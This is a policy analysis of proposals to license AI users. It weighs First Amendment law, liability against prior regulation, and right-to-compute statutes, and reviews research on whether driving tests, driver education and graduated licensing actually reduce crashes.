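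Wheeler nevertheless called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea". He wanted to keep its standards and its regulator but drop the licence. His model was the FCC's rule for products that emit a radio signal, which covered even a Tickle Me Elmo doll. The rule limits a product's effects, leaves the design to the maker, and applies to makers of every size. An engineer can measure a radio signal in a laboratory, but AI's effects are harder to define because whether a chatbot's answer does harm depends on who asked and what they do next.

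A lighter option is to require developers to tell the government what they have built. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register of the most capable models, without licences or mandatory safety standards. Before releasing a model, its developer would report facts such as its size, the computing power used to train it and the results of any safety tests. Businesses would have to check that any such model they used was registered, and developers who failed to register would be fined a share of their turnover. Registration would not make a model safer by itself, but a regulator needs to know that a product exists before it can test or recall it.

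A federal law on AI developers would also have to settle what happens to state laws. Under the Act of 1966, once a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may keep its own standard for that aspect only if it is identical. This let carmakers build one design for the whole country, but it also stopped states from requiring a safer one.

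## The case for open access, with liability for harm

Some people would let every adult use general-purpose AI without a test, background check or permit, and rely on lawsuits and prosecution to deal with those who do harm with it. Governments already treat pens, computers and chemistry textbooks this way, although criminals use all of them.

### A licence to read

Opponents of licensing equate requiring a licence to use a chatbot with requiring one to read. Barthold (2026) reports in *AI and the First Amendment* that 60% of Americans use AI to find information, and argues that restricting AI restricts these readers on the assumption that they "cannot be trusted to encounter ideas the state deems dangerous".

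Barthold writes mainly against laws that would dictate what a model may say, which a user licence would not do. But two Supreme Court decisions that Barthold cites concern requirements similar to a licence. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) concerned a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The card was free and the post office refused nobody, yet the Court struck the law down, partly because people might hesitate to tell the government what they wanted to read. *Thomas v. Collins* (1945) concerned a Texas law that required paid union organisers to get a card from the state before asking anyone to join. The Court held that Texas could not require even a card before a speech. A five-hour course and an exam would be a heavier burden than either card.

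The comparison with reading is weaker when the AI does more than answer questions. An agent can delete files, move money or scan a stranger's network, and a state may regulate those acts just as it does when people do them by hand. RealistSec's plan avoids much of the objection because it would leave public chatbots open and require licenses only for people who run autonomous agents.

*A Constitutional Right* compares AI to a bullhorn in an auditorium where most people have only their voices, and points out that the Supreme Court has let governments restrict loudspeakers. Those restrictions limited noise but did not require speakers to pass a test, so the comparison supports rules on how AI is used, such as a cap on automated posting, more than it supports licensing operators.

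### What the First Amendment allows

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, or stopping people from speaking until an official approves. A court may order the author of a libel to pay damages but will very rarely forbid its publication in advance. Punishment at least follows a trial about words that everybody can examine, whereas a licensing official can silence someone who would have done no harm.

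Opponents of AI licensing often cite *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a case about encryption software. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, so Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals panel ruled two to one that cryptographers use source code to express ideas. It found that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants no prompt route to a judge.

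*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. The panel also relied on people's ability to read source code, whereas nobody learns an idea by reading billions of numerical weights. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because Congress had targeted what such programs do, not what they express. An AI test could also avoid the faults the *Bernstein* panel found in the encryption rules. Fixed questions marked by a computer leave officials little discretion, and a law could let failed candidates go to court.

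In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court gave states more freedom to check people before they read. Texas requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Court upheld the law 6–3 under intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that target speech for its content. Few laws survive that standard, which requires the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest.

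The reasoning in *Paxton* is hard to extend to a competence test. The majority held that because states may keep minors from material that is obscene for minors, they may also require proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental. No comparable rule lets states stop adults from reading about chemistry or law because they cannot pass an exam. Unlike an age check, a competence test is also meant to turn some adults away.

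Critics of the decision worry about where it will lead. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent, quoted in Howe's *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites* (2025), would have applied strict scrutiny even to the age check, because the law burdens adults' access to protected speech based on its content. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* suggests that the ruling may lead to more online age checks.

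The First Amendment restrains only the government. Anthropic and OpenAI can refuse a customer on grounds that no public official could use.

### The "right to compute"

Some state legislators want to protect access by statute rather than wait for the courts. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computing tools for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest, which is close to strict scrutiny. The Act's definition of government actions includes a "test" and a "permit", so a state agency that wanted to test AI users would have to show that no milder measure would work.

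ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), a letter from the lobbying arm of a conservative legislators' organisation, says the bill's purpose is to make officials justify restricting a technology, rather than make citizens convince officials that it is lawful.

Montana's Act binds state and local government but not Congress, and it does not stop an AI company from vetting its customers. It names several compelling interests, including action against fraud and harmful deepfakes, but the list is open, and a court could very plausibly add preventing a mass killing. A later legislature could repeal the Act or write an exception into it.

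Few states have followed Montana. In late April 2026, LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), by a group that defends the powers of local government, listed five right-to-compute proposals in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, including an amendment to New Hampshire's constitution that had already failed. The New Hampshire House passed an ordinary bill in March, but the Senate sent it for further study on 14 May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026), and it did not become law. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* had cleared committee by August 2026 but had not passed the full House. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, the bill as introduced would have covered any "permit requirement" on lawful computing.

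States have been much more willing to regulate AI than to protect access to it. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counts 109 new state AI laws between January and the start of July.

It is also somewhat unclear whom the right to compute protects. According to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*, Montana's bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank whose board includes the bill's sponsor. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* calls the timing convenient for corporations racing to build data centres. The Act defines computing resources to include infrastructure as well as a student's laptop, though it lets governments act against nuisances that data centres cause.

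### Who gets the strongest models

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, opposes restrictions because of their effect on the balance of power. Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm, just as no manufacturer could build a computer incapable of sending a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the full model from the public and allow only a narrow, supervised service.

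People inside the AI companies would keep the full version. They could study it, alter it and use it to build better models, so their lead would grow. Anyone who wanted power would then try to join those companies, steal the weights or influence the officials who grant permission. Howard expects this to produce a society in which large companies, governments and criminals have the most powerful technology and ordinary people don't. He would give everyone access and rely on the many people who want to defend society to outmatch the few who want to attack it.

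Howard was attacking proposals to license developers, and his argument applies much better to some ways of licensing users than to others. A cheap test that nearly everybody passes would do little to concentrate power, just as the driving test has not restricted driving to an elite. Selective vetting, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, fits his prediction of concentrated power far more closely.

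Howard's confidence in the number of defenders is harder to accept for some dangers than for others. More defenders help if they can act about as fast as the attackers. In software they sometimes can, although patching is already the slow part of the work. A new pathogen could spread for months before anyone had a vaccine, however many people were working on one. Howard would secure the dangerous equipment, such as benchtop DNA printers. He admits this would be a big job, but thinks it would be much less invasive than restricting the world's computers. He would also require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and require safety checks before some of these connections. He therefore accepts prior control over certain uses, though not over access to the model.

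Howard also wrote in 2023 that "we have time" to learn before regulating. Less than three years later, Anthropic held back a model because it was so good at breaking into software.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, took up the argument about power in an August 2026 manifesto on superintelligence, urging society to "distribute it widely and give every person the ability to direct it". Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, replies that he overlooks computing power. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Meta is trying to catch up. Opening a model gives little power to people who cannot afford to run it. Fordham Law News' *Prof. Chinmayi Sharma Argues Open-Weight AI Models Aren't the Solution* reports a similar doubt that open weights are enough to democratise AI.

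Some writers go further and call access a right. Lehane (2025) argues for this in *To get AI right, it should be a right*, but he is OpenAI's head of policy, and his employer would gain from wider use. Frazier, in *To Avoid a Tokenocracy, Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, rejects Zuckerberg's plan to distribute advanced AI by auction because an auction does not guarantee anybody a share. Reslan, Malfacini and Chen (2026), in *Access to Generative AI*, suggest that access to a technology becomes a right rather than a privilege once people cannot participate meaningfully in society without it.

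In much of the United States, many people could not get to work without a car, yet every state tests its drivers. So a test can be justified even when people depend on a technology. But that dependence makes wrongly failing someone more harmful, which strengthens LaFollette's case for appeals and repeated attempts.

### Friedman on licensing boards

The economist Milton Friedman gave a different reason for distrusting licences in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He observed that pressure to license a trade usually comes from its members rather than its customers. Each member gains a good deal from keeping newcomers out, while each customer loses only a little, so only the members organise. They also tend to run the licensing board because they know the work. Friedman argued that American doctors had used their control over medical schools and licensing to limit their own numbers, and he wanted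 to abolish the medical licence.

Friedman preferred two milder measures. Under registration, people who do certain work must put their names on a list, but nobody can refuse them. He thought this reasonable for taxi drivers, because a passenger who has been robbed needs a way to identify the driver. Under certification, an authority vouches for the people who pass its test, but everyone else may still do the work. Al Hamadi's accessible certificate for chatbot users would be a form of certification, and Britain's driving licence of 1903 was very close to registration.

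Friedman's argument that licence holders will lobby for stricter entry depends on their gaining when others are excluded. Car drivers earn nothing when a stranger fails the driving test, and people who use a chatbot at home would likewise earn nothing from a harder exam. The danger is greater if the licence is for work. Under RealistSec's plan, only a licensed person could release an agent, so the first people to qualify could charge more if the exam then became harder. Lawyers and doctors might also support a test that kept the public from using AI instead of paying them for advice.

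Friedman also accepted harm to third parties as a real argument for licensing, an exception that matters for AI. A doctor whose incompetence starts an epidemic harms people who, unlike the doctor's patients, never agreed to the risk. But Friedman doubted that this argument explained most of the licences he saw.

### Liability or prior control

The alternative to a threshold is to make people pay for the harm they do. This can prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because people who expect to pay have a reason to be careful. Suppose a $200 precaution cuts the chance of a $1 million accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. It reduces the expected harm by $900, so someone who would have to pay for the whole accident will take it. A court could also find someone negligent for not taking it under the Hand formula, which says people should take a precaution when it costs less than the expected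 harm it prevents. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (Zhang, 2024) recommends a version of this formula for lawsuits over chatbots.

The incentive fails if the person cannot pay for the harm or probably won't be sued. Someone with only $50,000 to lose won't spend $200 on the precaution, because it saves them $45 on average. Someone who could pay in full but has a one in five chance of being sued saves $180, which is still less than the $200 cost. A person who spends *c* on care, causes harm *h* with probability *p(c)*, owns *w* and faces a lawsuit with probability *q* will minimise *c* + *q* × *p(c)* × min(*h*, *w*). Society's total cost is *c* + *p(c)* × *h*. The two are the same only if a lawsuit is certain and the person can pay for all the harm.

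The legal economist Steven Shavell used this reasoning in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) to identify four factors for choosing between liability and prior regulation. Liability works better if the people involved know more about the risk than the regulator does. Regulation works better if they could not pay for the harm, or if nobody is likely to sue them. Liability is usually cheaper to administer, because courts act only after harm happens, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. The table applies these factors to a driver and two users of AI.

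| Factor | Careless driver | User who publishes an AI-written libel | User whose AI-assisted act could kill thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | The driver about the road ahead; the government about speed, alcohol and eyesight | The user, who can check the claim | The user about their own intentions; governments and AI companies about which help is dangerous |
| Can the injurer pay? | Often only through insurance | Often, at least in part | No |
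| Would the injurer be sued? | Usually, since number plates identify the car | Usually, unless the author is anonymous | Perhaps not; the user may be dead or untraceable |
| Administrative cost | High for testing everyone, but accidents are frequent | Far higher for testing every writer than for hearing a few lawsuits | High for checking everyone; low for checking the few who want dangerous help |
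| Which approach the factors favour | Both | Liability | Prior control |

Driving is a mixed case, and governments use both liability and regulation. They require insurance so that drivers can pay damages. Shavell thought that combining the two approaches was often best.

Liability suits the libel better than prior control does. An examiner cannot know what a candidate will write next year, but the user can check the claim before publishing it. The victim can usually see the false statement and find out who published it. Liability still leaves some victims without a remedy, because lawsuits are expensive and a retraction may not repair a reputation. The threat of punishment also does not deter everyone, and some lawyers have kept citing invented cases in court filings despite it.

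Zhang expects competition to correct much of the false or biased information from chatbots, because users can compare chatbots with each other and with other sources. That would make licensing chatbots unnecessary, though Zhang accepts that privacy and copyright may need separate rules. The argument assumes that users do compare sources. Competition also offers no protection against dangerous instructions, which become more harmful as it makes them more accurate.

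No individual could pay for the catastrophe. US transport regulators value preventing one death at more than $13 million, so a thousand deaths would come to over $13 billion. Whether a user had $50,000 or $5 million, the penalty would be far smaller than the harm. Prison deters some people who have no money to lose, but it can't deter an attacker who expects to die. Investigators might also never establish where an outbreak began.

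Shavell's factors show when to intervene, but not that the intervention should be a competence test. Vetting users or removing the dangerous ability from the model would make more sense against an attacker who means to kill.

Supporters of open access could reply that the AI company should pay when the user can't. Howard would partly agree, but he thinks a toolmaker should normally be liable only if it was negligent or clearly contributed to the harm. Under a stricter rule, victims could recover money from companies far richer than the user, though even the largest company could not pay for a big enough disaster. The rule would also give companies a strong reason to demand identification, refuse risky customers and perhaps set a test of their own, which could bring back the threshold under private control.

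### Mill and the register of poisons

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill accepted that governments may act to prevent crime, but warned that they abuse this power more easily than the power to punish. He wrote that the state could rightly ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder, but that people also buy it for innocent and useful purposes, which a ban would prevent too.

Mill thought that the state could require a warning label, since no buyer could want to be unaware that a substance was poisonous. He rejected a rule that every buyer must have a doctor's certificate, because it would make poison expensive, and sometimes impossible to get, for people with legitimate uses. He proposed instead that the seller record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the type and quantity of poison, and the stated purpose. If there was no prescription, the law might also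 require a witness. These rules would delay honest buyers by a few minutes but make it much harder for a murderer to escape detection. Britain had introduced similar rules for arsenic in 1851.

A register improves two of Shavell's factors without keeping anyone out. It makes the injurer easier to find, and it makes a lawsuit or prosecution cheaper because the evidence already exists. Probasco and Murdick's system of numbered users would have much the same effect, but it would add training and vetting.

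Mill also opposed using examinations to bar people from a profession, because he thought this would give governments too much power. He wanted certificates to be open to anyone who passed. He would have limited the questions to facts and positive science to stop officials from influencing opinion. Applying that limit to an AI exam would address the worry that it might test obedience, but it would also rule out most questions about ethics.

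The comparison with poison fits some uses of AI better than others. Each entry in a chemist's register recorded one purchase of one substance, but a full record of someone's chatbot use might reveal their illnesses, debts, politics and private fears. People who knew the state could read it might stop asking questions, which is the harm the Court saw in *Lamont*. A register limited to dangerous biology requests or powerful agents would intrude much less, but it would need a seller to keep it, and there is no seller to do that when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

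Mill's reasoning supports stricter control in the worst cases. Recording a sale deters poisoners because they want to get away with the crime and because one bottle kills only a few people. Someone who wants a pathogen may not care about getting caught, and the pathogen could kill thousands. A complete recipe for one would have so few innocent uses outside specialist laboratories that it comes close to the kind of poison Mill was willing to ban.

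## Do licences and tests make operators safer?

There is less evidence that driving tests work than many drivers would guess, though people on every side of the argument about AI licences appeal to driving and most assume that the test works. Governments usually introduce a test alongside a minimum age, supervised practice, lessons or the threat of losing the licence, and any of these could reduce accidents even if the test did nothing.

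### Britain in 1935

Road accidents killed 7,202 people in Britain in 1933, a record at the time. Press Association's *Britain's Record List* reported that the bill introducing the driving test also brought back a speed limit and proposed heavier penalties for driving offences. Deaths exceeded 7,000 again in 1934, then fell by 1,000 within a year of the test's introduction, according to Press and Journal's *UK driving test celebrates 80th birthday* (2015).

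But casualties were already falling before the test became compulsory in June 1935. The speed limit took effect on 18 March. Dominion's *Large Decrease in Deaths on Road* (1935) reports that accidents killed 85 people in one week that spring, the fewest since weekly counts began 56 weeks earlier, and injured 3,185, down from 4,035 in the same week of 1934. *Calendar of events affecting road safety and traffic* records that the first pedestrian crossings appeared at about the same time.

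The early test also exempted most existing drivers, and examiners failed only about 7% of candidates in March 1935, though they were failing 37% by late 1939. Oliver Stanley, the minister who proposed the law, thought its real value would be in making learners display L-plates and drive with a qualified driver beside them. Any effect the test had on the national death toll can't be separated from the effects of supervised practice, the speed limit and the crossings.

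### When governments drop the test

Removing a test can reveal more about its effect than introducing one, provided the other requirements stay in place. Wisconsin came close to this in May 2020, when it responded to a pandemic backlog by letting drivers aged 16 and 17 skip the road test if a parent signed a waiver. They still had to complete a driver education course, lessons behind the wheel, 50 hours of supervised driving and six months without a violation (Network for Public Health Law, *Adjustments in Novice Driver Licensing Processes during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 2024). The state authorised about 172,000 waivers before the scheme ended in December 2023.

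Kristina Boardman, who ran the state's motor vehicle division, told Wisconsin Public Radio that 3.2% of the teenagers who used the waiver had crashed, compared with 3.9% of those who took the test. The Wisconsin Department of Transportation (2023) concluded that the waiver had "no negative effect on driver safety".

This comes closest to a study of the road test alone, but the two groups were not alike. About 88% of eligible families chose the waiver, and the teenagers who took the test may have included some whose traffic violations made them ineligible for the waiver. The parents who signed had also watched their child drive for 50 hours, far longer than an examiner does. The result suggests that a short road test adds little to a course and a lot of supervised practice, but the study didn't examine the effect of dropping all three.

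Georgia and Mississippi provide even less evidence. Georgia gave more than 20,000 people a licence without a road test in the spring of 2020, then ordered all of them to take one by the end of September. Mississippi permanently abolished its road test that July, but the old test had "basically consisted of driving around the parking lot", according to the state's public safety commissioner.

Evidence from South Korea suggests that stricter licensing may make drivers safer. *Effects of deregulation of the driving licence application process on road safety* (Oh, Eun and Kim, 2016) found that crashes, injuries and deaths increased after the government simplified its licensing process in 2010 and 2011. Deaths per 100,000 vehicles rose most steeply after July 2011. The reforms changed the whole process, so the study does not isolate the effect of the test. Its totals also cover every driver in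 the country, and only a small minority of them had new licences. Any harm from these new drivers should have grown slowly as their numbers increased, so something else may have contributed to the rise.

Harder tests do not clearly produce safer drivers either. *Learning to Drive Safely* reports that American researchers found no sign that states with harder tests had fewer crashes, although the tests differed so little that a benefit would have been hard to detect. NHTSA found that lengthening Connecticut's knowledge test had no measurable effect on how well prepared new drivers were. A very hard test, like England's or Japan's, does tend to delay driving until people are older, and this alone should reduce crashes among the young.

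In one American trial, researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham gave some learners an extra, demanding on-road assessment shortly before the state's official test. They estimated that it cut the learners' risk of a crash by 53%, according to Claims Journal's *Teens Who Receive Challenging Road Tests May Be Less Prone to Crashes* (2018). Learners may have benefited from finding out what they did badly. The estimated effect is much larger than any other in this field, so the trial needs repeating before a government relies on it.

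### The DeKalb County trial

Researchers have studied driving lessons far more thoroughly than driving tests. By the early 1960s about 30 American studies had linked driver education to fewer crashes and violations. Many compared teenagers who chose to take a course with those who didn't, and cautious teenagers are more likely to choose one. When other researchers allowed for differences such as intelligence and social class, the advantage shrank or vanished.

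NHTSA then paid more than $4 million for a definitive experiment in DeKalb County, Georgia. *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum* (Williams, Preusser and Ledingham, 2009) describes the course it tested. Analysts broke driving down into more than 1,700 behaviours, safety experts rated how much each one mattered, and the most important became the syllabus. The full course took over 70 hours, split between a classroom, a simulator, a closed track and public roads, with some driving at night. A normal American school course had 30 hours in the classroom and six behind the wheel.

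The researchers recruited 16,338 students who wanted a licence as soon as possible. They grouped them by sex, school grades and family background, then assigned them at random to the full course, a basic course or no course. The basic course had about 20 hours of instruction and one hour on the road, just enough to prepare students for the licence test. Specially recruited teachers taught both courses, so that better teaching could not explain a difference between them.

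Over the next two to four years, 27.5% of students in the two trained groups crashed, compared with 26.7% of untrained students. The trained students were slightly more likely to get a licence early (87% compared with 84.3%). In *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes*, a review for the medical research network Cochrane, Roberts and Kwan (2001) calculated that the true effect on crashes probably lay between a 2% reduction and a 9% increase.

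The DeKalb results are still disputed because they depend on which students are counted. The original report, *Evaluation of safe performance secondary school driver education curriculum demonstration project* (Stock, Weaver and colleagues, 1983), found that both trained groups had fewer crashes and violations in their first six months of licensed driving. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reanalysis put this early reduction in crashes at 13.1%. Walshe and colleagues consider the reduction important because new drivers crash most in those months.

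Williams and colleagues reject the calculation. Students were randomly assigned to the three groups but chose when to get a licence, so the random assignment did not make the licensed drivers in each group comparable. Untrained students who got a licence also reported driving more, which alone would give them more crashes. Counting everyone assigned to each group removes the advantage, and two of the reanalyses found that the full course did harm.

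This is the better method for judging a policy, because a government that offers a course is responsible for the extra drivers as well as the trained ones. It is less useful for finding out whether lessons teach anything. But even in the favourable calculation, the one-hour drivers did as well as those who had the full course. If 50 more hours of expert teaching made no difference, it is hard to credit the lessons with the improvement.

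Three smaller trials also found no lasting benefit. In the table, the Swedish result comes from Williams and colleagues, and the other figures, except the hours of training, come from Roberts and Kwan.

| Trial | Participants | Training | Effect on licensing | Had a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeKalb County, US | 16,338 school students | Over 70 hours or about 20, against none | 87% of trained and 84.3% of untrained students licensed | 27.5% trained, 26.7% untrained |
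| Australia | 779 men aged 17–19 | Three different courses, against none | No data | 42% in both groups |
| New Zealand | 848 students aged 15–18 | 12 hours in class and 16 in a car, half of them watching, against none | Men licensed after 111 days instead of 300; women after 105 instead of 415 | 16% trained, 14.5% untrained |
| Sweden | 17-year-olds | Professional lessons plus training with parents, against training with parents only | No data | More crashes among those with lessons in the first year, fewer in the second, no difference overall |

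All four trials measured the effect of training, not of the test. The Australian and New Zealand trials were too small to rule out a useful benefit. In Australia, the trained men scored higher on knowledge of traffic law and safety but crashed just as often.

Courses for people who already have a licence do no better. Another Cochrane review, *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* by Ker, Roberts and colleagues, combined trials with nearly 300,000 participants for some outcomes and could rule out even modest benefits.

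### Recent evidence in favour of training

Supporters of driver education point out that DeKalb predates mobile phones, modern cars and modern courses. Their best recent evidence comes from Ohio, where people who apply for a licence before 18 must take 24 hours of classes and eight hours of professional lessons, practise for 50 hours and hold a learner's permit for six months. Those who apply at 18 or later are exempt from all of these requirements.

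Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, followed more than 120,000 people who got an Ohio licence in 2018. Those licensed at 16 had 130 crashes per 1,000 drivers in the first year, compared with 180 for those licensed at 18, although younger drivers normally crash more. The 16-year-olds' crash rate was 28% lower before adjustment and 19% lower after the researchers allowed for neighbourhood income and education, time with a permit and performance in the test.

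In 2025 Ohio extended compulsory driver education to everyone under 21 (Ingles, 2025). The study gives some support to the package that under-18s had to complete, but it does not separate the effect of the lessons from the effects of the practice, the waiting period or the restrictions after the test. It also could not measure how far people drove, and an 18-year-old who needs a car to get to work may spend more time on the road than a 16-year-old who borrows one at weekends.

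The evidence from Oregon is weaker. The AAA Foundation reported that among 94,342 teenagers there, those who had taken driver education had 4.3% fewer collisions and 39.3% fewer traffic convictions. But the teenagers were not randomly assigned to the course, and if it had made them so much more law-abiding, it would probably have prevented more collisions. It is more likely that the teenagers who took the course were already more law-abiding.

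Denmark's 1986 driver licensing reform is one of the few successes. It required every learner to take classes and a written test, and to progress from a closed track to harder roads and night driving. Crashes then fell by 35% among the drivers it affected and by 17% among drivers aged 25 to 54, whom it did not affect. Because the reform changed both the test and the training, either could explain the larger drop among affected drivers.

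A new randomised trial may settle some of this. Since August 2024 Walshe and colleagues have been enrolling learners in Pennsylvania, which doesn't require professional lessons. One third get six hours with an instructor, one third get about two hours of online training in spotting hazards, and the rest take an online course on vehicle maintenance and seat belts. The researchers expect to finish in December 2027. With about 333 people in each group, they cannot reliably compare crash rates, so they will use a phone app to count how often new drivers brake hard, which other studies have linked to crash risk.

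### How training can make drivers worse

A course can increase crashes in two ways, by putting more inexperienced people on the road and by making them too confident.

Driver education can increase crashes even if it makes each driver safer, because it can lead more teenagers to get licences. If a course cut crashes per mile by 5% but led 10% more teenagers to get a licence, and each drove as far as before, crashes would rise by 4.5% (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). Easy access to driver education has repeatedly increased the number of teenagers who get licences. When some Connecticut high schools dropped their courses, 73% fewer 16- and 17-year-olds got licences and crashes fell substantially.

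Louisiana's driving course reduced crashes among 15-year-olds by delaying when they got their licences. From 1993, 15-year-olds who wanted a licence had to take a 26-hour course costing several hundred dollars, or wait until 16 and take a six-hour one. About a third fewer got a licence at 15, and crashes per 15-year-old, licensed or not, fell by 11 to 20%. These figures imply that crashes per licensed 15-year-old rose by a fifth to a third, perhaps because those who paid for the course were the ones who planned to drive most. There is no sign that the course made the people who took it safer drivers.

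Overconfidence is a particular problem with courses in advanced skills, such as skid control. Williams and colleagues cite three studies in which young people who took such courses, especially men, crashed more than comparable drivers who had not. A driver who has learned to handle a skid may see less reason to slow down on ice. Even racing drivers have worse driving records on ordinary roads than other people of the same age and sex who drive as far.

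The Swedish researcher Nils Petter Gregersen tested this mechanism directly in 1996. He taught one group of young drivers to brake and swerve as skilfully as possible, and showed another group that they could not rely on their skill in an emergency. Afterwards the first group rated themselves as more skilful but performed no better. Sweden and Finland have since built courses around showing drivers their own limits, with encouraging but inconclusive early results.

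A larger trial of motorcyclists had a similar result. Rebecca Ivers and colleagues (2016) randomly chose which of about 2,400 newly licensed riders in the Australian state of Victoria to offer on-road coaching. The coached riders crashed as often as the others and reported more confidence, speeding and near misses. A 2010 Cochrane review of rider training found most of the research too poor to support a conclusion, but suggested that compulsory courses might reduce crashes by putting people off riding. The coaching trial did not test that effect, because its riders already had licences.

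### Why graduated licensing works better

Graduated licensing relies less on instruction than on supervised practice and temporary limits on night driving and passengers. Teenagers who have been taught the dangers of either may still be swayed by friends, habit or the wish to show off. The limits keep them out of those situations, provided the teenager or a parent takes the limits seriously.

The evidence for graduated licensing is better. A 2011 Cochrane review by Kelly Russell and colleagues covered 34 studies and reported a median fall of 15.5% in crashes per head among 16-year-olds in the first year. Three American studies found that graduated licensing cut fatal crashes among 16- and 17-year-olds by 8 to 14%, according to NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011). Stricter laws also work better. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage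 drivers*, a national study of 1996 to 2007, found that states with laws rated "good" had 30% fewer fatal crashes per head at ages 15 to 17 than states with laws rated "poor", while states with "fair" laws had 11% fewer.

These studies compare whole packages of law, so they combine the effects of delay, practice and restrictions. Some of the benefit comes from teenagers who are not driving at all. *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* partly avoids this problem by counting crashes per licence in the Australian state of Queensland. It reports that single-vehicle crashes per 10,000 new drivers' licences fell by 11.5% a year after a stricter system began there. Fewer licences cannot explain this fall, although less driving by each licence holder could.

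The largest doubt about graduated licensing concerns what happens after the restrictions end. In *Graduated driver licensing and fatal crashes involving 16-19 year old drivers*, Masten and colleagues (2011) analysed fatal crashes in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1986 to 2007. The programmes were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but 12% more among 18-year-olds, to whom the restrictions no longer applied, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers*.

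One possible reason is that some teenagers wait until 18 to avoid the rules, then start driving alone with almost no practice. Another is that restricted drivers reach 18 with less experience of driving at night or with passengers. In Ohio, people licensed at 18 had spent less time with a permit than those licensed at 16 and crashed more, which fits the first explanation. If that is the main cause, the remedy is to apply the system to all beginners, as Queensland and Northern Ireland largely do, instead of dropping it.

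Some places have lifted licence restrictions early for teenagers who take driver education. This raised crash rates, according to the IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers. It is some of the clearest evidence that the restrictions prevent more crashes than the lessons do, because these teenagers had more lessons but spent less time under restrictions.

Practice probably helps as well. Virginia Tech's *New study* (2025) tracked teenagers through nearly 110,000 miles as learners and 380,000 miles alone, and found that those who had practised more drove more safely. Many of the teenagers never completed the 45 hours that Virginia requires. The study did not assign amounts of practice, so keen and careful families may account for part of the difference.

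Taking licences away can also improve behaviour, at least for a while. José Castillo-Manzano and Mercedes Castro-Nuño (2012) combined studies of penalty-point systems from several countries and found that accidents, injuries and deaths initially fell by 15 to 20%, but the effect seemed to wear off in under eighteen months. These studies come closest to isolating the effect of the power to withdraw a licence, because the drivers had already passed their tests. But governments often introduce penalty points alongside more policing and publicity. Drivers may slow down because they expect to be caught, then speed up again once they find they seldom are.

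### Pilots and gun owners

Since May 2017, many American private pilots have been able to fly without an FAA medical certificate if they have a check by an ordinary doctor and take an online medical course. The FAA later told Congress that it had found no difference in accident risk between these pilots and those who kept the certificate. This is evidence about only the medical part of a licence, because the flight test and the review every two years stayed the same. The scheme also admits only pilots who have held an FAA medical certificate since July 2006, so doctors had already screened out some people unfit to fly.

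The evidence on gun licences concerns vetting more than skill. Alexander McCourt and colleagues (2020) compared Connecticut and Missouri with weighted combinations of other states. In 1995, Connecticut began requiring handgun buyers to get a licence, which involved a background check, an application to the police and eight hours of safety training. Its gun homicide rate was then about 28% lower than expected from the comparison. Missouri repealed its permit law in 2007, and gun homicides there were about 47% higher than expected.

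Connecticut's law combines vetting and training, so its result alone cannot show which one mattered. Missouri's permit required a visit to the sheriff and a background check but no course, which suggests that vetting accounted for much of the effect. Each estimate still covers a single state and depends on how well other states serve as a comparison. In its 2020 review of gun research, the RAND Corporation found moderate evidence that background checks by licensed dealers reduce gun homicides.

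### Midwives and home repairs

Evidence from occupational licences is different because the person at risk is usually the customer. American states and cities began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) used those differences to estimate that licensing cut deaths among mothers by 6 to 7%. Some of the laws required an examination, others required training or hygiene inspections, and officials could remove midwives who broke the rules, so the estimate does not separate the effect of examinations from that of the other measures. Midwives' preparation varied greatly in those years, and a woman in labour could rarely judge whether her midwife knew how to prevent infection.

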